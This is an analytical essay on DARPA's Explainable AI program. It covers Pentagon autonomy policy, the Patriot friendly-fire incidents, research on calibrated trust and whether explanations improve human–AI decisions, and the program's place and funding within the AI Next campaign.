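Suppose a drone turned back halfway through a search. If the cause was a headwind, the operator can send it out again on a calm day. If it mistook a lake for the edge of the search area, she should keep it away from lakes. The flight path might look the same in both cases, so she needs to know why the drone turned back in order to choose its next mission well.

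Both users have time to read an explanation. The analyst can look at an alert again, and the operator studies the drone's behaviour after it has landed. By choosing them, Gunning gave himself an easier problem than explaining AI to a crew under attack, who must decide within seconds.

Gunning had little evidence that analysts and operators needed explanations. For analysts, he cited one complaint, which he may have heard after he wrote the call for proposals, since he dated the meeting only to "early in the program". For operators, he was predicting a future need, since he told TechTalks that autonomous systems trained by deep learning were "not quite out on the field yet". Most teams tested neither group in their first experiments, recruiting paid online volunteers or college students instead.

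### The Pentagon's push for autonomy

The Pentagon had been trying for several years to get more out of autonomous systems. In July 2012 the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises it, published a study called *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the board urged the Pentagon to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions". One obstacle it identified was that commanders and operators didn't trust autonomous functions to work as intended in every situation.

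In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the effort that became known as the Third Offset Strategy. The United States had offset the Soviet Union's larger forces twice before, with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. The third offset was to rely heavily on AI and autonomy. Robert Work, the deputy secretary who led it, wanted computers that would help commanders decide and unmanned vehicles that would fight alongside crews. Such teams work badly if people ignore the machines or follow them when they are wrong.

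The Defense Science Board returned to the subject in a study dated June 2016, two months before the call. It again treated trust as a major obstacle and was concerned about systems whose behaviour is hard to observe, predict, direct or audit. The board also wanted new ways to test software that learns.

Gunning's request for AI that users could "appropriately trust" and his phrase "artificially intelligent partners" both fit this background. But he mentioned neither the board's studies nor the Third Offset in his case for the program, so one can only infer that they influenced him. They do help explain why his argument would have appealed to DARPA's leaders. An agency that answers to the Pentagon could present explainability as a way to get machines into use, a more practical goal than satisfying curiosity about neural networks.

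### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon had a separate policy for weapons, Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets on their own once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets a person has selected. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions.

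The Pentagon wanted to prevent "unintended engagements", in which a weapon damages something its operators never meant to attack. FAS quotes the directive's list of possible causes, which includes jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

The directive also required controls that trained operators could readily understand and that showed the weapon's status. Gunning wanted systems to explain their choices as well. A status display might show an operator that a weapon has locked on to a vehicle, but not why it chose that vehicle.

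The directive shows how the Pentagon thought about controlling autonomy, but Gunning didn't design XAI to satisfy it. He told TechTalks that DARPA didn't engage with the question of lethal autonomous systems, and he asked readers to assume that the military would use AI for "all sorts of non-lethal tasks".

The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 but left its core unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive again and required yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending on July 24, when Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) discussed the continuing dispute over what counts as an autonomous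 weapon.

CSIS argues that the definition should cover software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets, as well as the drone or missile that delivers the force. Under that definition, a program that only flags vehicles for Gunning's analyst could become part of a weapon system if its alerts led to strikes. Gunning's line between lethal and non-lethal tasks would then be hard to draw.

The Pentagon's plans for people's role in targeting are also changing. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The doctrine looks ahead to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring"; at present, a person initiates them. Someone who only monitors has to notice when to step in, and people often do that poorly when a machine is usually right.

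### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

Psychologists had studied this problem for decades, mostly in cockpits and control rooms. In a 1997 article, *Humans and Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the main ways people's reliance on automation goes wrong. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, for instance by failing to watch it or accepting its advice without checking. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped, and false alarms are a common cause. An operator who has heard 50 false alarms may switch the warning off and miss a real one.

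They also used the term *abuse* for cases where designers or managers automate a task without enough thought for the people who will have to work with the result. An operator's mistake may therefore stem from a designer's or manager's earlier decision.

In their 2004 review *Trust in Automation*, John Lee and Katrina See called trust *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust tends to produce misuse, and too little disuse. They also described the *resolution* of trust, meaning how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a network is right 95% of the time by day and 45% at night, an analyst who trusts it moderately at all hours has poor resolution, even if her trust is about right on average.

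Lee and See advised designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. Gunning similarly told TechTalks that users should end up with a "much more calibrated idea" of how to use the AI, "instead of blindly trusting or mistrusting" it. Press coverage omitted some of this. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself*, which covered the call in August 2016, said that people won't make full use of AI until they trust it not to fail. This addresses only disuse. It also sets a standard that no machine-learning system could meet, and a user who came to believe that a system wouldn't fail would risk misusing it.

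### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air-defence system killed three allied airmen during the invasion of Iraq. A Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies them partly by how they fly. The crew can let the system fire automatically or approve each launch. On March 23 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men on board. Its computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. On April 2 another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

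A British board of inquiry found many causes for the loss of the Tornado. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover missiles worldwide, though they could have been limited to those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification system, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge, wasn't working. The battery was waiting for some of its communications equipment, so the crew had a poorer picture of the airspace. Their training had prepared them to react quickly and trust the system, and they had about a minute to decide.

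The Defense Science Board reached a similar view in 2005, reporting that Patriot operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense against a heavy missile attack, when nobody could consider each target separately. But coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties in the war while Iraq fired only a small number of ballistic missiles, so most objects in the sky were friendly. With so many aircraft and so few missiles, even a classifier that rarely mistakes an aircraft for a missile can produce a dangerous number of false alarms.

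The crew clearly relied too much on the automation, though they had done much as their instructors taught them. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, this over-reliance was "misuse", and behind it was "abuse", the introduction of automation by designers and managers without due regard for its effects on human performance.

The Patriot incident supports DARPA's concern about trust more than its remedy. The Patriot's computer applied criteria that engineers had set, so the crew's trouble didn't come from an opaque neural network. An explanation such as "fast, descending towards you, no identification reply" might have made someone wonder whether a damaged aircraft was coming home. With a minute to decide and a possible missile on the way, it might also have persuaded them to fire. The crew would probably have gained more from tighter criteria, working communications and training on how often the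 computer was wrong.

### A thousand alerts

A little arithmetic shows what a user gains from appropriate trust. Suppose a network sends an analyst 1,000 alerts, of which 800 are good leads and 200 are false alarms. She can pass on or reject each one. The table compares five analysts, with invented numbers:

| What the analyst does | Good leads passed on | False alarms passed on | Right decisions |
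|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every alert | 800 | 200 | 800 |
| Rejects every alert | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Rejects 200 alerts at random | 640 | 160 | 680 |
| Tells them apart perfectly | 800 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Tells them apart fairly well | 720 | 60 | 860 |

An analyst who accepts everything the network recommends misuses it and puts her name to 200 mistakes. She could avoid them by rejecting everything, but she would then discard 800 good leads. Rejecting everything may still be safest for her career if her superiors punish wrong recommendations and never learn about missed leads. The risk of blame in Gunning's anecdote could therefore lead to disuse just as easily as to a wish for explanations.

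The third analyst knows that the network is right 80% of the time and accepts 80% of its alerts, but she has no way to choose between them, so she does worse than the analyst who accepts them all. Knowing the average accuracy can help her decide whether to use the network, but to do better than the network she needs some idea of *which* alerts are wrong, a quality of trust that Lee and See call resolution.

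The last analyst recognises 90% of the good leads and 70% of the false alarms. She makes 60 more right decisions than the one who accepts everything, and only about 8% of the recommendations she signs are wrong, down from 20%. But she also loses 80 good leads. Whether that is a good trade depends on what each kind of error costs. If a missed lead costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, then

cost of accepting everything = 200*F*

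cost of judging each alert = 80*M* + 60*F*

Judging each alert is better than passing them all on only if the harm from a missed lead, *M*, is less than 1.75 times the harm from a false alarm, *F*. If a missed lead might be a planned attack and a false alarm wastes an hour of someone's time, the analyst should pass everything on, despite her skill. Judging 1,000 alerts would also take her nearly 17 hours, at one minute per explanation.

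So explanations have to make the analyst good enough at spotting errors to justify the time she spends and the good leads she rejects, not just make her feel better informed.

### The case for testing

Someone could accept all of DARPA's views on appropriate trust and still doubt that users need explanations. They might argue that trust is warranted when engineers have tested a system thoroughly, proved what they can about its limits, and made clear who is responsible for its failures.

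Testing directly measures what the user cares about. If a drone completes 300 test missions without failing, the user can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of missions of the same kind. A drone with a 1% failure rate would complete all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An explanation of a single decision can't support such an estimate. The explanation may also be false, and the user has little chance of finding out.

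Tests can also provide trust resolution. Suppose that 700 of the analyst's 1,000 alerts come from daytime pictures and 95% of those are right, while 300 come from night pictures and only 45% are right. That makes 800 good leads, 665 from daytime pictures and 135 from night ones. If engineers tell her these accuracy rates, she can accept the daytime alerts and reject the rest. She will then make 830 right decisions, compared with 800 if she accepted everything, without reading any explanations. She could also forward the daytime alerts and spend her time checking the 300 doubtful ones, which would probably be better still.

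Engineers can also limit what a system does without being able to explain its decisions. Gunning told TechTalks about Assured Autonomy, a separate DARPA program to keep the behaviour of AI systems within specific bounds. If a simple, well-tested program takes control whenever a drone approaches the edge of its permitted area, the operator can be fairly confident that the drone will stay inside, even if she doesn't know why it was heading for the edge.

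The argument about responsibility may be the hardest for DARPA to answer. Gunning's analyst complained that she would take the blame for the algorithm's mistakes. An explanation could make her position worse, because her superiors could point out that she had seen the reasons and signed anyway. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over a "moral crumple zone". If the network is wrong 20% of the time, the people who chose it for the job should answer for that rate, and the analyst should answer only for errors she could reasonably have caught. Changing the rules on who signs for what would divide responsibility this way without new technology.

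The Pentagon's weapons policy relies mostly on testing and responsibility. According to ASDNews, the department requires "extensive testing, reviews and management oversight" before it approves a weapon system. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the 2023 directive still requires commanders and operators to use autonomous weapons with appropriate care and within the law of war.

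Critics of the 2026 revision defend the same safeguards. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) expressed concern about any revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". According to his office, he also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, which is still a reasonable question more than two decades after the Patriot shootdowns.

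### When conditions differ from the tests

DARPA replied, as in the call, that field conditions differ from test conditions. The 300 successful missions support conclusions only about missions of the same kind. If they all took place over land, they are little evidence of how the drone will behave over the sea.

Engineers also cannot test every situation. If ten features of a mission matter, such as wind, light and terrain, and each can take four values, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or slightly more than a million. Engineers can test only a small fraction of them and must judge which of the others are similar enough to the tested ones to be safe. Knowing why the drone acts as it does helps with that judgement. For example, if it navigates by following roads, the operator has good reason to expect trouble at sea, even if the drone has never failed a test.

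Gunning told AFCEA about a network that researchers had trained to tell pictures of huskies from pictures of wolves. When they looked at which parts of each picture it was using, they found that it identified wolves by the snow, which appeared in all the wolf photographs and none of the husky ones. The network could score nearly perfectly on test photographs with the same pattern. Anyone who sees that it relies on snow can predict that it will call a husky in the snow a wolf. The analyst's wet tarmac, which raised the network's score for suspicious trucks, is the same kind of problem.

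Engineers should have tested the system on huskies in the snow, but somebody had to suspect the snow first, and the explanation raised that suspicion. The new test can then check whether the explanation was right. Explanations can therefore help people choose better tests, and neither can easily replace the other. Lee and See had likewise advised designers to show people both a system's past performance and, in a form they could understand, how it worked.

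The reply is stronger for systems that keep learning after testing. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out that developers can measure how a fixed system performs in known scenarios and identify its weaknesses before deployment. A system that adapts in the field may no longer behave as it did when they certified it, and an enemy can feed it misleading data. Its latest explanations might then give the operator information that the old test results lack. Still, an explanation only helps if she sees it in time, and it may be safer to stop the system from learning until engineers can test it again.

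This dispute affects Gunning's two users differently. The operator is also a tester, since Gunning's call described "test pilots or operators" who would conduct operational tests to determine how and when to use a system. She can read an explanation, form a suspicion about lakes or roads, and fly another mission to check it, so she hardly has to choose between explanation and testing. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, seems to have seen some connection too. Its *XAI* (2022) listed the program among its projects of interest, although the listing largely repeats DARPA's own rationale and isn't an independent endorsement.

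The analyst can't run another test on this truck. If she suspects the wet tarmac misled the system, she can tell the engineers, but she must still decide whether to sign. Test results would help her with ordinary pictures, and clearer rules about blame would make her job fairer. An explanation is worth adding only if it helps her catch errors she couldn't have anticipated from the test results. Because DARPA limited research on trust, the program's experiments didn't compare explanations with test results in this way.

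## Do explanations give users appropriate trust?

DARPA's case for explainable AI assumed a chain of causes. Explanations would help users understand a system, understanding would lead them to trust it when it was likely to be right and not otherwise, and they would then make better decisions. Experiments can test each link separately:

| Link | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
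|---|---|---|
| Explanations improve understanding | Users who see them are better at predicting the system's answers in new cases | Users feel better informed but predict no better |
| Understanding calibrates trust | Users who understand more accept more right advice and reject more wrong advice | They accept more of both |
| Calibrated trust improves decisions | Users who can sort right advice from wrong make more right decisions | They sort it well but decide no better |

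In a yes-or-no task, calibrated trust leads almost automatically to correct decisions, because rejecting a wrong "yes" leaves only the right answer. With more options, a person may recognise a wrong answer and still not know the right one.

Self-reports fit the proposed chain from explanation to understanding to trust well. In a survey of 342 AI users in South Korea, *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* found that people who considered AI more explainable also reported understanding it better, and that this understanding went with greater trust. But trust was more strongly associated with how accurate people thought the AI was. Self-reports also can't show whether people relied on the AI when they should have.

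### More trust, but not better decisions

Explanations seem to be associated with slightly more trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, which means explainability accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, which don't show whether the trust was warranted.

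*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the people alone or the system alone, whichever did better, by 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). They did better than people working without AI, by 0.64 standard deviations. Explanations made no significant difference to either result.

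People's own skill mattered much more. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people trying to recognise fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the system was right 73% of the time, and together they reached 69%. On bird pictures, people scored 81% alone, the system again scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system.

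Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the same research and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Experimenters told participants the right answer after each case in only 10 of the 74 papers. When participants saw explanations without this feedback, the human and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but when participants got both, the pair performed 0.30 standard deviations better.

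That second estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. None of the studies compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. Still, the result makes sense, because people can hardly learn how useful an explanation is if they never find out whether the answer was right.

### Can users predict the system?

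*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, measured people's understanding of a model separately from their trust in it. About 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, which in its simplest version used two facts about each apartment, while others saw only the model's estimate. People who saw the simple formula were better at predicting what the model would estimate, so they had understood it.

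But this understanding didn't help them trust the model appropriately. They didn't follow the model more closely when doing so would have helped them, and people who could see a formula were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

The XAI program had a similarly limited success. Its team at Rutgers worked with GE Healthcare on software that looks for collapsed lungs in medical images. To explain a decision, the software shows radiologists a few of the examples it learned from, chosen to teach them how it decides. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the program's last manager, reports that radiologists could predict the software's answer better than they could predict the patient's condition. They had learned something about the software, but to use it well they also needed to know when it was wrong.

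Users who only feel that they understand a system may rely on it too much. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who scored higher on an objective measure of how well they understood the system's inputs also made better decisions with it. But participants' perceived understanding and trust partly explained why those with explanations accepted more wrong advice. These are correlations, so they don't prove that overconfidence caused the mistakes.

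Knowing where a system fails does seem to help users. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research from 2019 in which people with an accurate picture of a system's failures worked better with it, even though the system's accuracy hadn't changed. Gunning wanted users to have this knowledge, and he listed "When do you fail?" among their questions.

### Following right and wrong advice

People can make better decisions after reading explanations without getting any better at spotting errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, a language model made by OpenAI, and half of them also read the model's written reasons. Three car experts supplied the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that 75% of the advice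 was right. The share of right decisions was therefore

right decisions = 0.75 × (share of right advice followed) + 0.25 × (share of wrong advice rejected)

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Right decisions | 62.4% | 65.4% |

Explanations raised accuracy by three percentage points, a barely statistically significant gain. People followed right advice more often but rejected no more of the wrong advice than before, and the experiment gave no good evidence that they had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

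The model in this task was right 75% of the time, so almost anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores. If they had followed both right and wrong advice one percentage point more often, they would have gained 0.75 points and lost 0.25. Someone who always agreed with the model would have scored 75%, well above either group.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two extra verdicts from the model, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. When these verdicts agreed, people followed the model's overall advice more often, even though the researchers had made sure the advice was no more accurate in those cases. When the verdicts disagreed, people behaved much as they did without them, and the extra information didn't help them catch mistakes.

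Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had already noticed this problem in earlier research. Several studies had reported that explanations helped people, but the systems in those studies were much more accurate than the people. In one, people judged about 51% of hotel reviews correctly on their own and about 75% with the system's help, which was still less than the roughly 87% the system got right alone.

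Bansal and colleagues chose cases in which the system was about as accurate as a person, to make blind agreement less useful. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: deciding whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law-school entrance test. For the reviews, participants earned five cents for each correct answer and an extra bonus if they scored above 90%. The system scored 84%, so copying it wouldn't earn them the bonus.

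On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the system's answer and its confidence, which was also better than the system alone. They scored 88% when the words that had most influenced the answer were highlighted as well. Adding explanations brought no significant further gain in any of the three tasks.

That average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the system's chosen answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the system was wrong. Most people could spot the system's mistakes on these reviews without help, which may have made them wary of it.

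*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found that most of the gain in accuracy on its visual reasoning tasks came from seeing the AI's prediction. No additional kind of support did significantly better than the others, though showing the system's probabilities had the highest average score. A probability is much easier to produce than an explanation, so DARPA's case depends on explanations doing better than probabilities.

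The XAI program's teams ran user studies with about 12,700 participants, 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example online. Turek reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations that took a lot of effort to interpret could make performance worse. The Berkeley team found that letting people advise a self-driving system raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone did, though this doesn't show that the extra trust was appropriate. Turek also reported that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, the opposite of what Bansal and colleagues found on two of their three tasks. Turek gave no figures, and the teams studied very different tasks, so it is hard to tell how widely his finding applies.

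### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it reflects what the model computed. Users can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but they usually can't tell whether it is faithful.

The law-school questions are an extreme case. Bansal and colleagues found no software that could write reasonable explanations for them, so one researcher condensed a test-preparation book's explanations of the correct answers and made up a supporting argument for each incorrect one. When the system chose wrongly, participants read a sensible human-written argument that had nothing to do with the system's computation, and it unsurprisingly misled some of them. GPT-5.1's reasons for its car valuations may have a similar fault, since a language model can write a fluent case for a verdict without describing how it reached that verdict.

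Heat maps can mislead in the same way, because they show which parts of a picture mattered to a network but not how the network used them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives an example using a photograph of a dog. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks convincing on its own, but the map for "flute" marks nearly the same parts of the photograph.

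Researchers can test whether an explanation depends on what a model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, which erased what the networks had learned. Some popular explanation methods still produced heat maps very similar to those from the trained networks. A user who found those maps persuasive was probably responding to the outlines of objects in the picture.

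Faithful explanations can also mislead. Suppose a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, and a system wrongly labels it positive because of the praise. Highlighting the praise shows the real reason for the label, but Bansal and colleagues point out that a reader could easily stop there and miss the complaint. They also tried replacing the system's highlights with ones chosen by a person, and accuracy on the reviews didn't improve significantly. Better explanations of single decisions may therefore not be enough.

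### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, engineers should build models that people can read instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She had helped develop Bayesian Rule Lists, one of Gunning's examples of an interpretable model.

Part of her argument is that if a separate explanation matched the original model in every case, nobody would need the original. So any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. If it matches the model in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which ones.

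This objection is strong against simple models that imitate complicated ones, but weaker against explanations with narrower claims. "Wet tarmac raised this truck's score" can be true without describing everything else the network did, although the analyst learns less from it than she would from a readable model.

Rudin also denied that readable models have to be less accurate. She reprinted DARPA's chart of the trade-off between accuracy and explainability and called it fictional. Her main counterexample is a short list of rules that uses age, sex and earlier offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Florida, it did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula.

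Turek reported another result that doesn't fit the chart. A Berkeley technique called Guided Zoom checks whether a network is using the same kind of evidence it used in training. It raised accuracy on pictures of aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%, and on birds from 82.3% to 85.0%. So work on explanation can make a system more accurate, although this network was still opaque.

The usual reply to Rudin is that some tasks need opaque models. Age and earlier offences already mean something to a person, so a short rule can use them directly. But nobody has written a short list of rules that recognises trucks in photographs, or handles speech or ordinary language, as well as a deep network does.

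In 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked people to imagine choosing between a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients and an AI surgeon that cures 90% but can't explain how it works. Most patients would presumably want the better odds. Rudin would answer that people often face no such choice, because nobody has seriously tried to build a readable model that does as well.

For images, she pointed to networks that identify a bird by comparing its parts with parts of stored pictures, and that show the user the comparison. This gives people more to check, but it doesn't explain why the network rated two patches of feathers as similar. Engineers can build both a readable model and an opaque one to measure how much accuracy the readable one loses on a particular task, and for tasks with a few meaningful inputs they should probably try the readable one first.

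A readable model wouldn't solve the problem of trust by itself, though. In the apartment experiment, the people who missed large errors could see the model's actual formula.

### When explanations have helped

Explanations have helped when they made an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted a wrong answer. On harder ones, people with explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. The effect was larger when the explanations were easier to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid them more for right ones.

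Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so people had little reason to check. Giving people several kinds of explanation at once increased their mental effort, according to *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review that covers 20 papers on explainability.

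A maze is an unusually favourable case, because anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it runs into a wall. Few explanations can be checked so completely. If a network flags a truck because of its markings, the analyst can quickly confirm that the markings are there, but she still has to know whether they are suspicious.

Knowledge of the subject probably helps users judge when to trust an AI's advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. This experiment is some of the best evidence for DARPA's view, because the participants were experts in the task, like the users Gunning had in mind. But the review also lists it among three experiments that found over-reliance or a related bias, and an overall score can rise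 just because people accept more advice.

Showing people the evidence behind an answer, along with the system's reasons for it, may also help. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who made more use of the AI's explanations reported relying on the AI more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. But wary people may be more inclined to look at evidence, so the effect of showing it still needs to be tested.

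Feedback is promising for the reasons Berger and colleagues gave, but it isn't sufficient. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the participants who judged beer and book reviews learned after each review whether they had been right. They still did no better with explanations than when they saw only the system's confidence.

The drone operator, one of Gunning's two users, can get feedback by flying another mission, but the other user, the analyst, may never learn whether a truck she reported was suspicious. Unless someone tells her how her cases turned out, she will have explanations but no feedback, the combination that did worst in Berger and colleagues' analysis.

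## How did explainable AI fit into the AI Next campaign?

The XAI program was already under way when DARPA announced AI Next on September 7, 2018, so the campaign took in XAI rather than creating it. Gunning and Aha report that XAI's teams had finished the first of their four years that May. But for AI Next, DARPA had to say where explanation belonged among its other work on AI, and the agency's budgets show how much it was willing to spend on explanation.

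### The announcement

Steven Walker, DARPA's director, announced AI Next at the end of a symposium near Washington. DARPA (2018) said it would invest more than $2 billion over several years in "new and existing programs". The agency already had more than 20 programs to advance AI itself and more than 60 that applied it, for example to let radios share frequencies or to find and repair weaknesses in software.

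In 2018, DARPA listed four limits of second-wave systems: they need large amounts of good training data, don't adapt to changing conditions, offer few performance guarantees, and can't explain their results to users. Gunning had built his 2016 case for explainable AI on the last of these.

The campaign had five areas, which DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* describes:

| Area | What DARPA wanted |
|---|---|
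| New capabilities | More military uses of AI, and automation of slow Pentagon business such as security clearances |
| Robust AI | A better understanding of how AI systems fail |
| Adversarial AI | Protection against doctored inputs, corrupted training data and cyberattacks |
| High-performance AI | Systems that need less electrical power and less labelled data |
| Next-generation AI | Systems that explain their actions and reason with common sense |

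Explanation appears only under next-generation AI, though it would have fitted at least as well under robust AI. DARPA justified the work on robustness by pointing out that people understand AI's "failure modes" poorly, and Gunning wanted explanations to help people understand those failures.

DARPA's goals for Pentagon paperwork were much more definite. It wanted to vet people for security clearances in a week and approve software for use in a day. The announcement included no comparable target for explanation, although the XAI program had its own evaluations.

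### What XAI cost

DARPA's budget requests to Congress list XAI separately. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from its request of May 2017 and its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018 and 2019). Each fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | DARPA's request | Latest figure in these documents |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | – | 11.1 |
| 2018 | 23.8 | 17.4 |
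| 2019 | 22.0 | 18.8 |
| 2020 | 26.1 | 26.1 (request) |

The latest figures add up to about $73 million. No figure is available for fiscal 2021, the program's last year, so the full cost was probably higher. Gunning's estimates at the 2016 briefing implied $25.6 million to $96 million over four years for the builders alone, so the program seems to have cost roughly what he expected.

According to Breaking Defense's *DARPA Eyes More 2022 Funds To Improve AI Reliability* (2020), the campaign was to spend its $2 billion over five years, which averages $400 million a year. Inside Defense reported that DARPA requested $409 million for AI research and development in fiscal 2020. XAI's $26.1 million was 6.4% of that. Its share of the whole campaign was smaller because it ended in 2021. If it received another $26.1 million in 2021, its total from fiscal 2019 onward would be $71 million, or about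 3.5% of the $2 billion.

XAI accounted for a small share of the campaign's funding but was larger than the average program. DARPA's *AI Next* describes a portfolio of "some 50" programs, which works out to $40 million each.

DARPA didn't say how much of the $2 billion was new money. The part of its budget that contained XAI gives a partial answer. That part covered language software and cooperation between people and machines. In February 2018, seven months before the announcement, DARPA planned to spend $91 million on this work in fiscal 2020. In March 2019 it asked for $161 million and attributed the increase to new AI programs. Over fiscal 2020 to 2023, the later plan exceeded the earlier one by $328 million. The larger account that includes this work grew by only $251 million over the same years, so DARPA probably moved some of the money from other computing research. It also gave this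 part of the budget a new name that included "Artificial Intelligence."

In this part of the budget, at least, AI Next was more than a new label for old programs. Most of the growth went to programs other than XAI, whose share of the total fell from 25% in fiscal 2018 to 16% in the 2020 request.

DARPA made a slightly different case for XAI to Congress than Gunning had made to researchers. In all three budget requests, it wrote that systems must explain themselves if developers, users and senior leaders are to "feel confident enough to deploy and use" them. Gunning had asked for appropriate trust, which sometimes means less confidence, as when an explanation exposes a system's mistake. An agency asking for money naturally stresses getting machines into use, and the teams still had to measure appropriate trust. But anyone who judged XAI by the budget documents alone might have counted a well-founded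 loss of confidence as a failure.

In its 2019 request, DARPA was still pursuing the computational model of explanation that Gunning wanted from the psychologists. It told Congress that the model would predict how well a system's explanations worked, and that these predictions would improve in fiscal 2020.

### Highnam's three thrusts

Peter Highnam, DARPA's deputy director, used the three waves to explain the campaign to senators in March 2019. According to Highnam, DARPA would do three things:

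- give second-wave AI robust foundations
- apply second-wave AI aggressively wherever it was suitable
- explore and create third-wave AI

Two of these concern existing kinds of machine learning. DARPA had advertised AI Next as a campaign for the "next wave", but Highnam evidently thought the current one still needed a lot of work. In July 2020, when he was acting director, he told reporters that training neural networks was "still a bit of black art". He also said he wouldn't trust his life to an autonomous system without human controllers, as Breaking Defense reported.

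DARPA classed explanation as next-generation AI, but most XAI teams were trying to explain deep networks, the main second-wave technology. If they succeeded, the analyst would have a second-wave system that could explain its answers, and DARPA would lose one of its four reasons for wanting a third wave.

DARPA could argue that a good explanation needs some of what the third wave was supposed to provide. Highnam (2018), in *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, illustrated XAI with the sentence "This is a Russian tank, it has a rounded front fender." For this explanation to be true, the system has to represent the fender as a separate part and use it to identify the tank. That is a modest step towards a model of tanks, though much less than understanding a battlefield. A few XAI teams went further, such as UCLA's, which also modelled causes and goals.

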